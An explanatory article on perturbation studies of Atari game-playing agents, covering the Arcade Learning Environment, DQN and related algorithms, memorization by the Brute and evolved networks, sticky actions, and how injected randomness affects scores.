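# Perturbation studies of Atari agents: shifted objects, recolored screens and injected randomness

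## How do agents learn Atari games, and what counts as a perturbation?

In a perturbation study of an Atari agent, researchers train a program to play an Atari 2600 video game, make a small deliberate change to the game, and measure how much of the program's skill remains. The change may be a paddle that sits a few pixels higher, a wall of bricks in a new color, or a joystick move that takes effect a frame late. Programs with very high scores often lose most of their score after such a change. Researchers ran most of the founding experiments between 2015 and 2019 and still use the method. *JAXtari* (2026), a rewrite of more than 45 Atari games for modern accelerator chips, includes modified versions of its games for this kind of test.

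The programs learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it, without being shown the correct moves. In February 2015 Google DeepMind published an agent called the deep Q-network, or DQN, that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, using the same network design and tuning parameters for all of them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that in more than half of the games it played at over 75% of the level of a professional human player. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it. Perturbation studies test whether such an agent has grasped what balls, paddles and walls do.

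### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets a program play Atari 2600 games and read the score through Stella, an open-source emulator. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and a cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a palette of 128 colors. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions, including doing nothing.

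The console's 128 bytes of memory hold the game's latent state, meaning the underlying variables, such as object positions, from which the console draws the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, treat the memory as the real state of the emulator, because its contents and the joystick input are enough to infer what comes next. An agent normally receives only the screen image. An experimenter can therefore either change the memory and let the game draw the result, or leave the memory alone and edit the image.

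Time in the ALE runs in frames of 1/60 of a second. The reward at each step is normally the change in the score since the step before. An episode is one playthrough, from a reset of the game to its natural end, which is often the loss of the last life. The policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes, and training aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

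return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number no greater than 1. DQN used 0.99, so a point earned 100 decisions from now counts as about 0.37 of a point earned now. Published scores are undiscounted totals for an episode.

### From the screen to the network

Agents rarely receive the screen as a person would see it. With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between, which leaves 15 decisions per second. Atari hardware sometimes drew an object only on every other frame, and the slow fade of a 1970s television hid the gaps. To keep such objects visible, the usual pipeline merges two successive frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, then converts the picture to gray and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement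 Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first DQN paper, cropped the picture to a square because its graphics-card code required square input.

The last step is frame stacking, which gives the network the four most recent pictures together. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the need for it with Breakout, where a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction. According to *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), four pictures taken four frames apart cover 16 emulator frames, or about a quarter of a second. Many pipelines also clip rewards, so that every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1. Clipping lets the same learning parameters work for games with very different scoring, but the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one. The experiments in *JAXtari* still used frame skipping, stacking and the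 84 by 84 gray image as standard conventions.

These conventions change a perturbation before it reaches the network. Each pixel of the shrunken picture covers about 1.9 columns and 2.5 rows of the original screen, so moving a paddle by one pixel only slightly changes the gray along its edges. A color change that preserves brightness disappears in the conversion to gray. A delay of one frame is a quarter of the interval between two decisions.

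### Four learning algorithms

DQN trains a network to estimate action values. The value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes acts at random to explore. After a move that earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training adjusts the network's weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action a′. Because consecutive frames are nearly alike, DQN stores recent experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it.

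*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) corrected DQN's tendency to overestimate these values. It reports that the network has about 1.5 million weights and learns each game separately from 200 million frames, which took roughly a week on one graphics card. Those frames amount to about 38 days of continuous play.

Actor-critic algorithms learn the policy directly. One output of the network, the actor, gives a probability for each action, and another, the critic, estimates the expected return from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version called A3C, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel. The copies are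 in different parts of the game at any moment, so their experience is varied enough that A3C doesn't need a replay memory. A2C is the same method with the copies synchronized.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, keeps several updates from the same batch of experience from pushing the policy too far and ruining it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), removed the incentive for large steps. With the clipping parameter at 0.2, raising the probability of a successful action from 0.50 improves the training objective only until the probability reaches 0.60. PPO remains a common baseline in perturbation studies. *IMPALA* (2018), by Espeholt and colleagues, is an actor-critic design for large-scale computing. According to the survey *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), its actors only play and send their experience to a central learner,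 which does all the training. The actors' copies of the policy lag slightly behind the learner's, so a correction called V-trace reweights their experience.

All four algorithms adjust the network to earn more reward in the unmodified game. None has a term in its objective for following the ball. If some other feature of the screen predicts the right move equally well during training, the network may come to depend on it. A feature that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task depends on is called a shortcut.

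### Open-loop and closed-loop control

An open-loop player follows a fixed sequence of actions, whatever appears on the screen. In Breakout, it might press the button to serve, hold the joystick right for eleven steps, wait for forty, and then hold it left for nine. An unmodified ALE game is deterministic (the same start and the same actions always give the same outcome), so a good sequence works every time. A closed-loop player chooses each action based on what it observes, such as moving left when the ball is coming down to the left of the paddle. Suppose the paddle starts five pixels further left than usual. The open-loop player's paddle will be five pixels out of place at the first bounce and may miss the ball, in which case the rest of the sequence is useless. The closed-loop player moves a little further to compensate and keeps playing.

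A network such as DQN is closed-loop by construction because its input is the screen. But when every episode unfolds in almost the same way, the network can memorize an action for each familiar screen and use the screens for little more than keeping time. Its score in the ordinary game would be no different from that of an agent that follows the ball.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a game's image, objects, rules, start or timing, made to test an agent. Experiments differ in which of these they change.

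| What the change touches | Example | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and their timing | A joystick move takes effect one frame late | Picture, objects and rules |
| Starting position | The agent takes over in the middle of a person's game | Appearance and rules |
| Pixels | The bricks turn from red to green | The latent state and the rules |
| Objects | The paddle sits a few pixels higher | Most of the picture, and the way the ball bounces |
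| Rules | The ball passes through bricks as it breaks them | Controls and, at first, the picture |

One way to perturb an agent's actions is to use sticky actions, where the emulator has a set probability at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of the agent's new one. The ALE's current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, lists 25% as the default probability in the latest version of each game. Researchers vary the starting position mainly with no-op starts, which begin an episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions, and human starts, which use a position taken from a person's play. These two kinds of start are not equally severe. DQN's evaluation used up to 30 "do nothing" actions, but according to the Farama Foundation, Breakout stays frozen until the player presses the button, so a no-op start there does not change the screen.

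*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests pixel changes in Breakout by recoloring either the bricks or the score display and wall above them. It compares agents trained with A2C, PPO, DQN and a DQN variant. The two recolored areas contain a similar number of pixels, so if one change hurts an agent more, the reason is more likely to be the agent's reliance on that part of the screen than the size of the change. Changes to the rules sometimes need no programming, because the original cartridges included game variants. The ALE offers Breakout in 12 modes and two difficulty levels.

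The rows of the table overlap. Moving the paddle up, for example, also changes the pixels, and it may put the game into an unreachable state, a valid position that no sequence of actions in the original game can produce. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), which tests agents in a physics simulation, separates noise on an agent's observations and actions from changes to the world itself, such as stronger gravity or a push. In Atari, recoloring the screen or delaying an action affects only what the agent sees or how its actions reach the game, and the game itself stays the same. A new start, a moved object or a new rule puts the agent in a different situation, where the best response may also be different.

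### Changes at test time and changes during training

Experimenters can train an agent on the ordinary game and change the game only for the test. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the changed game. It shows what the agent learned to rely on. For instance, if the agent's performance collapses when the bricks change color, its policy depended in some way on the old colors, although the task did not.

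When the change is also present throughout training, the experiment measures whether the algorithm can find a policy that copes with that kind of variation. Researchers mostly use sticky actions this way. An agent that scores well after training with them can tolerate an occasional repeated action, but its score is not evidence that it can handle a recolored screen. Failure in a zero-shot test does not show that the algorithm could not learn the changed game, because the agent had no experience of it. Published accounts sometimes call both results "robustness", and the two are easy to confuse.

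### The human-normalized score

Raw scores cannot be compared across games: a perfect result in Pong is 21 points, while random play in Video Pinball earns more than 16,000. Researchers therefore rescale them so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* lists Breakout scores with no-op starts of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the human tester, and 401.2 for DQN in 2015. DQN's human-normalized score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 13.3, which papers usually write as 1,327%.

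The reference scores depend on the test conditions. With human starts and a longer time limit, the Breakout scores were 1.6 for random play, 27.9 for the human and 303.9 for DQN, which gives DQN a normalized score of 1,149%. DQN's raw score was 24% lower than with no-op starts, but its normalized score was only 13% lower because the human reference had also dropped. In Video Pinball, the human reference under human starts (15,641) was below random play (20,452). This makes the formula's denominator negative, so an agent with 148,884 points would get a normalized score of about −2,670%; the published table has the same number with a plus sign. A perturbed game may have no human reference, and a researcher who uses the original game's figure assumes that people would find the two versions equally hard.

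### Why the usual test hides brittleness

Machine learning researchers usually test a system on examples it did not encounter in training, but Atari research has usually trained and tested each agent on the same game. The ALE's designers did divide the games into a training set and a test set. They chose their algorithms' settings on the training games, then had the algorithms learn each test game from scratch. This tests whether a learning method works on new games, but not whether a trained agent can handle anything beyond the version it practiced on.

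Van Hasselt and colleagues warned in 2015 that, in a deterministic game with a single starting point, an agent could learn to remember sequences of actions with little need to generalize. Varying the starting point does not remove the problem, because some features of a game never change. In ordinary Breakout, for example, the paddle always stays on the same row of the screen. A policy that moves the paddle toward the ball wherever the two are would earn the same score, over any number of ordinary episodes, as one that works only when the paddle is on its usual row. An experimenter would have to move the paddle to a different row to find out which policy the agent had learned.

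## Can an agent score well without reacting to the screen?

An agent can score well in a deterministic game without reacting to the screen, by repeating a sequence of moves that worked before. People playing on the original console could hardly do this, because variations in their timing changed the game.

### Where the games got their randomness

The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of chance. Programmers commonly used a linear feedback shift register, which shifts a short row of bits one place at each tick and fills the gap with a combination of the existing bits. The resulting numbers look random, but the starting value, or seed, determines all of them, and the seed had to be stored on the cartridge. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, describe how programmers got around this. Some games drew from the register on every frame, including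 those of the title screen, so the numbers in play depended on how long the player took to start. Other games used the player's moves for variation. Adventure needed random numbers for a bat that steals and hides objects, and River Raid needed them to make enemies move less predictably.

A program adds no such delay. If it starts on the same frame every time and makes the same moves, the register produces the same numbers and the bat steals the same objects. A reset can also leave different values in the console's timers, registers and memory, but according to Machado and colleagues, the ALE contains code that prevents this and gives every episode an identical start.

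### The Brute

Machado and colleagues fully describe the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit this. It records everything that has happened in its games as a tree, without a neural network or any measure of similarity between situations. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node represents one history, meaning the complete list of actions and observations up to that point. In a deterministic game, the observations add no information because the actions determine them.

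Because an action taken after a given history always has the same result, the Brute needs to try it only once to know the reward and the next screen exactly. At the end of an episode it works back from the last action to the first, updating the value of each:

q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b)

This is the formula that DQN trains toward, except that it uses the history h instead of the situation s and does not discount later rewards. Here h′ is the history that follows, and b is any action available after h′. The Brute gives untried actions a value of minus infinity, so q(h, a) is the best total it has obtained after taking action a, and the true best is at least as high.

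In the next episode the Brute takes the highest-valued action at each node of the tree, except for rare random actions that might lead to something better. In the published experiments the chance of a random action was 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier visits to the node. With natural logarithms that is about 0.7% at a new node and 0.07% after a thousand visits. The paper's description of the algorithm gives a similar formula, but with a rate roughly ten times higher. When a random action leads to a new part of the tree, all the actions there are untried and have the same value. The Brute breaks ties at random, so it plays the rest of that episode at random.

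Take a game with two actions, left (L) and right (R), that ends after three steps.

| Episode | Actions | Rewards | Value of L at the start | Value of R at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, R, L | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | untried |
| 2 | L, R, R | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | untried |
| 3 | R, L, L | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the first episode, the Brute chooses L, R, L at random. Working backwards, the final L is worth 0, the R before it is worth 1 + 0 = 1, and the opening L is worth 0 + 1 = 1. In the second episode, the Brute repeats L and R, then switches to R on the last step and earns 2, which raises the value of the opening L to 3. In the third, it deviates on the first step and earns nothing, and afterwards it returns to L, R, R.

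Now suppose that R, R, R would earn 10 on the last step. The unlucky third episode made this reward harder to find. The Brute assigns an opening R a value of 0, though its true value is 10, so it must deviate from its preferred action on the first step. It must deviate again on the second, where L has a known value of 0 and R is untried, and then happen to choose R on the third. If it acts at random 1% of the time, and half of those random actions match what it would have done anyway, its chance of finding the reward in any one episode is 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.5, or one in 80,000.

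Real games have far larger trees. In the experiments the Brute chose among 18 actions on every fifth frame, so 50 million frames of training gave it 10 million decisions. Six decisions cover half a second of play and have 34 million possible sequences. The Brute can succeed only because single actions matter little in most Atari games, and many different sequences lead to a decent score.

In 2018, Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN in five deterministic games. They averaged scores over the last 100 episodes before 50 million frames, using 24 runs of the Brute and five of DQN.

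| Game | The Brute | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 3,501 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 673 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 4,687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,397 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.2 |

The Brute's algorithm explains its lead in Space Invaders. Even random shooting hits some aliens. If the best game so far ended with a fatal hit, acting differently shortly before the hit may keep the player alive, and a few more seconds of random play then add points. The Brute keeps every such gain and builds on it.

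In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. A third of the 18 joystick combinations push the chicken up and a third push it down, so random play makes little progress, and cars knock the chicken back. Until a crossing succeeds, there is no reward to pass back up the tree. After the first crossing, the Brute has to find the second by random play too, because what it recorded about dodging cars applies only to the history in which it was recorded. DQN's network, by contrast, applies what it has learned to any crossing that looks similar. Long games with late rewards are therefore hard for the Brute because its search has trouble reaching the rewards. The delay doesn't reduce their value, since they are undiscounted.

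An earlier comparison was much more favorable to the Brute. The short 2015 conference version of *The Arcade Learning Environment*, by Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling, reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues repeat the figure but point out that it came from a different evaluation protocol. Their own protocol counts the episodes that random deviations spoil, which may put the Brute at a disadvantage. The 45 wins are good evidence that memorization could compete with the learning methods of 2015, but they don't contradict the table.

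### Networks that evolved to memorize

The Brute stores its memorized moves in a tree that anyone can inspect, but a neural network can store a sequence of moves in its weights, where it is much harder to recognize. Hausknecht and Stone studied one such agent, which they called memorizing-NEAT. NEAT (Neuro-Evolution of Augmenting Topologies) breeds neural networks instead of training them step by step. It starts with simple networks, favors those that score well, and creates new ones by combining them, altering their weights and occasionally adding connections.

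The agent came from experiments in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014). For each game, the researchers bred 100 networks at a time for 150 generations, and each network's fitness was its score in a single deterministic episode. Because a fluke repeats exactly in a deterministic game, selection preserved networks that survived by one, though they would probably fail the next time in a game with real randomness. Hausknecht and Stone compared the agent, memorizing-NEAT, with randomized-NEAT, which had evolved with a random action on 0.5% of frames. Randomized-NEAT scored lower in the unmodified games but tolerated randomness better, while memorizing-NEAT, like the Brute, lost much of its score when the experimenters added noise.

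The 2014 experiments also included a direct test of memorization. Hausknecht and colleagues replaced the game screen with a grid of random values, using a fixed seed so that the same sequence of grids appeared in every episode. The grids contained no information about the game, so a network could use them only to track time and learn which move to make at each moment. The table compares the best NEAT networks from these runs with ones that received the positions of on-screen objects.

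| Game | Random play | Network given noise | Network given objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 30.8 |
| Space Invaders | 157 | 1,138 | 1,481 |
| Seaquest | 114 | 860 | 944 |
| Video Pinball | 14,130 | 426,194 | 253,986 |
| Breakout | 0.8 | 5 | 43.6 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −16 | 15.2 |

In Freeway, Space Invaders and Seaquest, the networks without a view of the game scored fairly close to those with one, and in Video Pinball they scored higher. In Breakout and Pong they barely improved on random play. Blind search works poorly in ball games because the paddle must be in the right place at the right moment for every return, and a mutation that changes an early return usually ruins all the later ones. Across all 61 games, NEAT did significantly better with objects as input than with noise, but the networks given noise still performed about as well as agents trained with SARSA(λ), an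 older reinforcement learning algorithm that received information about the game.

An agent can also be open-loop for part of the time. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (2015), Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues evolved networks that received object positions but skipped 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions. In Seaquest, the networks scored best when they skipped 180 frames, holding each action for three seconds. They averaged 2,258 points, against 1,705 for the original DQN of 2013. In Breakout, they always scored 0 with the same setting. Machado and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents can memorize action sequences and ignore the state of the game. It is weaker evidence than the Brute, because the networks did receive the state at every decision, but it does show that some games require very few reactions. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping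 in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise starts from the premise that many Atari agents learn better policies with frame skipping, sometimes with skips as long as 180 frames.

### Do ordinary trained networks play open-loop?

The Brute is designed to exploit determinism, and evolving agents on single episodes strongly encourages them to do the same. Agents trained by standard reinforcement learning receive the screen at every decision, so we might expect them to use it. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) examined whether they do by converting trained networks into small diagrams that a person can read.

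The researchers used A3C to train agents on six deterministic games. The agents' networks were recurrent, meaning that they carried a memory of 32 numbers from one step to the next. The researchers then trained two more networks to compress the memory and the screen features into codes made up of −1, 0 and +1, and inserted these networks into the agent. This left the agent with a finite number of memory states and distinct observations, so its behavior could be written as a Moore machine, a diagram in which every state has a fixed action and the next observation determines which state follows. Finally, the researchers used a standard procedure to merge equivalent states, which gave the smallest diagram.

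In two of the six games, Freeway and Bowling, the machine encoded every screen as the same observation, so the picture could not affect the next action. The Freeway agent had a single state and pressed Up at every step. It scored 21 points, fewer than DQN's 32.2 but far more than the Brute's 1.1, although the Brute could have represented the same policy. The Bowling agent made an opening series of moves and then repeated a loop. It scored 60 points, more than the 42.4 published for DQN. Koul and colleagues remark that the loop was not obvious from watching the agent play.

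An agent that always presses Up would do well in many perturbation tests. Recoloring the cars wouldn't affect it, and Hausknecht and Stone note that randomly repeating the previous action makes no difference to a policy with only one action. An unchanged score after a perturbation therefore isn't enough to show that an agent understands the game.

In the other four games, the machines used observations to choose actions. The Pong agent won 21–0 using only the current observation and no memory, while the machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing used both. Converting the network to a machine lowered the score from 773 to between 377 and 423 in Breakout and from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430 in Space Invaders, so the diagrams for those two games describe a weaker player than the original network.

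Much the same group followed up with *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020). They suspected that merging states hid how the agents made decisions, so they worked with the full, unmerged machines. They looked for decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. At each one, they removed the branches one by one, sent the agent down the most common branch instead, and kept the change if the score held up. If no decision points remained, the agent was following a fixed sequence.

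None remained in any of the seven deterministic games tested. The Breakout agent still scored 404 points, the Space Invaders agent 1,820 and the Pong agent 21. The result was the same for agents trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm from 2018, including one that scored more than 380,000 points in Seaquest.

In Pong, the agent won each point with nearly the same shot. Before the branches were removed, its simplified machine had one decision point, which it reached once per rally. The ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rallies, and the network had learned a separate routine for each, although either routine was good enough on its own. A map of the pixels that influenced the choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could wrongly suggest that the agent was judging the shot. In Ms. Pac-Man, the influential pixels included the places where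 Pac-Man or a ghost might be, but removing the branches did not lower the score, and Danesh and colleagues conclude that the agent used those pixels as arbitrary landmarks.

The two studies appear to disagree about Pong: the first found an agent that only reacts to the screen, and the second found one that doesn't need to. Both can be true in a deterministic game, because a network that reacts to familiar screens may be using them only to tell when to make each move.

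For the same reason, the second study's result is weaker than it seems. Anyone could record a perfectly attentive player's moves in a deterministic game and replay them for the same score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that a successful fixed sequence must exist in such a game, but they argue that nothing forces a network to learn one, and say they had expected the observations to matter. Yet many of their machines resemble recordings. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states and 1,270 different observations, so almost every state had occurred with only one screen. Such a state cannot count as a decision point, even if the network would have reacted to a different screen. The pruning shows that the agents didn't need the screen in the games they played, but it cannot show that they would ignore a ball in an unexpected place. The evidence from Freeway and Bowling is stronger because the code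 for the screen never varied there, even though Koul and colleagues had trained the compressing networks on games with many random moves.

The pruning method does not turn every agent into a fixed sequence. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing with random variation, it removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one machine and 19 of 249 in another. The results were less clear for Atari games with added randomness. In early experiments, the machines from different episodes shared some states, but most of their states were separate. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the method may not work on games that vary, or that the networks may have stored many fixed sequences and, when a new screen appeared, continued with the one that matched it best.

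## What does injected randomness do to Atari agents?

Researchers have tried several ways of making ALE games vary between episodes to stop agents from relying on memorized moves. Some of these methods leave the games mostly deterministic, and some also hurt the performance of agents that had memorized nothing.

### Five ways to add randomness

| Method | What varies | Is the game deterministic after the start? |
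|---|---|---|
| No-op start | How many "do nothing" actions come before the agent takes over, usually 0 to 30 | Yes |
| Human start | The position in a person's game from which the agent takes over | Yes |
| Random action noise | Whether a random action replaces the agent's choice | No |
| Random frame skip | How many frames each action lasts | No |
| Sticky actions | The frame on which a new action takes effect | No |

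No-op starts with a limit of 30 produce at most 31 versions of a game. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) point out in *Go-Explore* that this defeats a single memorized sequence, but an agent can still exploit everything after the start. It could in principle learn 31 sequences and use the opening screens to choose the right one. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with no-op starts, and that in Freeway the waiting makes no difference.

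Human starts put the agent in much more varied positions, but the game is just as predictable from there. They also make scores harder to interpret. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer win 21 points. Machado and colleagues add that researchers have difficulty choosing meaningful positions without introducing their own bias.

Random action noise resembles the random exploration that DQN does during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports that in DQN's standard 2015 test, the agent acted at random on 5% of its decisions, in addition to the no-op start. At 15 decisions per second, that is a random action about every 1.3 seconds. Replaying a recording of moves could hardly have achieved DQN's published scores under those conditions, at least in games where one wrong move matters. The drawback is that a random move can ruin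 careful play. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, a single hop off the edge loses a life.

OpenAI's Gym, a library of test environments, included random frame skips. Each action starts immediately, so the agent has perfect reaction time, but the action lasts for a random number of frames, during which the agent cannot respond to new events. This also complicates discounting, because the number of frames before a reward ten decisions away can vary.

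### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions in place of all these methods. They wanted randomness that lasted the whole episode, required no change to the emulator, and did not make games harder for agents that weren't relying on determinism. The rule has one parameter, the stickiness s. If the agent chooses action a at frame t, the emulator executes

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − s, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability s,

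where Aₜ₋₁ is the action it executed on the frame before.

Suppose the agent has been holding the joystick left and switches to right. On the first frame, the emulator repeats left with probability s. If it does, it may repeat left again on the second frame, also with probability s, and so on until the new action gets through. For left to run exactly k extra frames, the emulator must repeat it k times and then fail to repeat it once:

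P(k extra frames) = sᵏ(1 − s)

Machado and colleagues swap s and 1 − s, printing the formula as (1 − s)ᵏs. This contradicts their own definition. With s = 0.25, the printed formula gives a new action a 25% chance of starting on time, but under their rule the chance is 75%.

With the recommended repeat probability of 0.25, a new action is delayed by one frame 18.75% of the time, by two frames 4.7% of the time, and by a third of a frame on average. Once the new action has run for one frame, it becomes the previous action, so further repeats change nothing. An agent that decides every fourth frame therefore loses a whole decision only when the emulator repeats the old action four times in a row, which happens 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴).

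These delays are small, but they add up over a memorized sequence. The probability that the sequence runs exactly as recorded depends on how many times the action changes, not on its length. With 20 changes, that probability is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and on average five of the changes come late.

With sticky actions, an agent can also try to cancel its previous move. In Q\*bert, a player about to land on the edge of the pyramid can release the joystick, and the old move will probably stop before it carries the player off. If the environment instead imposed a fixed or random delay, the old move would continue until the delay had passed.

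*STORI* (2025), a benchmark and classification of random environments, classifies sticky actions as randomness that affects only what the agent's actions can influence. With sticky actions, an enemy that moves independently of the player still follows the same schedule in every episode. Colors, layout and rules also stay the same, and agents trained with sticky actions can still fail when any of these change.

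### Two evolved agents under noise

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone tested three kinds of randomness on the two evolved agents described earlier: memorizing-NEAT, which had evolved in deterministic games, and randomized-NEAT, which had evolved with occasional random actions. They wanted to find one that would lower memorizing-NEAT's scores without lowering randomized-NEAT's. They ran both agents on 61 games and converted the scores to z-scores, which measure how far a result lies from the average for that game. The results therefore rank the conditions but do not show how many points the agents lost.

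The first kind of randomness was a no-op start of up to 499 frames, or about eight seconds. It changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where the agent scored zero with or without it. But it also badly hurt randomized-NEAT's performance, and Hausknecht and Stone concluded that this kind of randomness might be too harsh.

Next, the researchers occasionally replaced the agents' choices with random actions. A probability of 0.005 per frame, or one random action every 3.3 seconds on average, was enough to make memorizing-NEAT's performance collapse. Randomized-NEAT coped better, as one would expect, since it had evolved with the same amount of noise.

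Random repeats, the forerunner of sticky actions, separated the two agents best. They did as much damage to memorizing-NEAT as random actions did but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, probably because a repeat is a much smaller error. It extends the agent's current action by a sixtieth of a second, whereas a random action may send the agent the wrong way. An agent that reacts to the game can correct the smaller error more easily, but for an agent that replays memorized moves, even a one-frame delay is enough to mistime every later move. Randomized-NEAT had evolved with random actions but not with repeats, so its result is also some evidence that tolerance of one kind of noise carries over to another.

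### The Brute and DQN with sticky actions

Machado and colleagues repeated their comparison of the Brute and DQN with stickiness set to 0.25. The table shows their results alongside random-play scores from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, which used a different test with no-op starts and a five-minute limit.

| Game | Random play | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
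|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute fell close to the level of random play in all five games. A single late move can take it outside its recorded tree, where it can only play at random. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and very little elsewhere, and its small gains in Seaquest and Space Invaders are within the variation between runs.

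Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. This seems to slightly understate the effect on their third algorithm, Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed screen features. Its score fell by almost a fifth in both Space Invaders, from 723 to 583 points, and Asterix, from 4,173 to 3,411.

The scores in the DQN columns come from the end of training, so the agents scored with sticky actions had also trained with them. Machado and colleagues did not test whether the policy DQN learned in the deterministic game would still score well with the same noise. A comparison in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, has the same limit. It covered DQN and a stronger successor called Rainbow, each with and without sticky actions. The noise usually lowered the scores, but Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN.

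### A policy that had not trained with the noise

Salimans and Chen (2018) ran a test of this kind in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. Montezuma's Revenge sends the player through a series of rooms full of traps, and rewards are so rare that random play earns one only about once in half a million steps. To get around this, Salimans and Chen recorded a 15-minute demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They then trained the agent with PPO, starting it near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point on, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

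The finished policy scored 74,500 points. Salimans and Chen then tested it with three kinds of randomness that had not been part of its training.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 74,500 |
| No-op start, 0 to 30 actions | Most games reached at least 71,500 |
| Sticky actions, s = 0.25 | 10,000 on average |
| Random action on 1% of decisions | 8,400 on average |

This policy would have passed the no-op test for robustness, then the most common check in Atari research, but sticky actions removed 87% of its score. The policy chose its actions with a little randomness, so it never repeated the demonstration exactly. It had learned to handle deviations of that size, but not much larger ones.

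Some of the lost score is due to the game itself, because a mistimed jump in Montezuma's Revenge kills the player's character. Salimans and Chen mention, without giving figures, that similar disturbances also lowered human players' scores, though by less. They could not say how consistent the result was because training one agent took 128 graphics cards two weeks. The experiment shows that a trained network can be this brittle, but one policy in one unforgiving game is weak evidence about DQN in Breakout.

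### Starting in the middle of a person's game

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) provide broader evidence on how policies handle unfamiliar starting positions. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they introduced human starts because the emulator is deterministic and they wanted to test agents in situations they might not have trained on. For each of 49 games, they sampled 100 positions from a professional player's game. The agent played on from each position until the game ended or total playing time, including the human's part, reached 30 minutes. Only points the agent earned itself counted.

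| Game | DQN, no-op starts | DQN, human starts | Random play, human starts | Human, no-op starts | Human, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 125 | 165 | 8,503 | 7,536 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 246 | 804 | 4,757 | 4,556 |
| Zaxxon | 4,977 | 831 | 475 | 9,173 | 8,443 |
| Alien | 3,069 | 570 | 128 | 6,875 | 6,371 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 16.2 | −18.0 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| Demon Attack | 9,711 | 12,835 | 208 | 3,401 | 3,443 |

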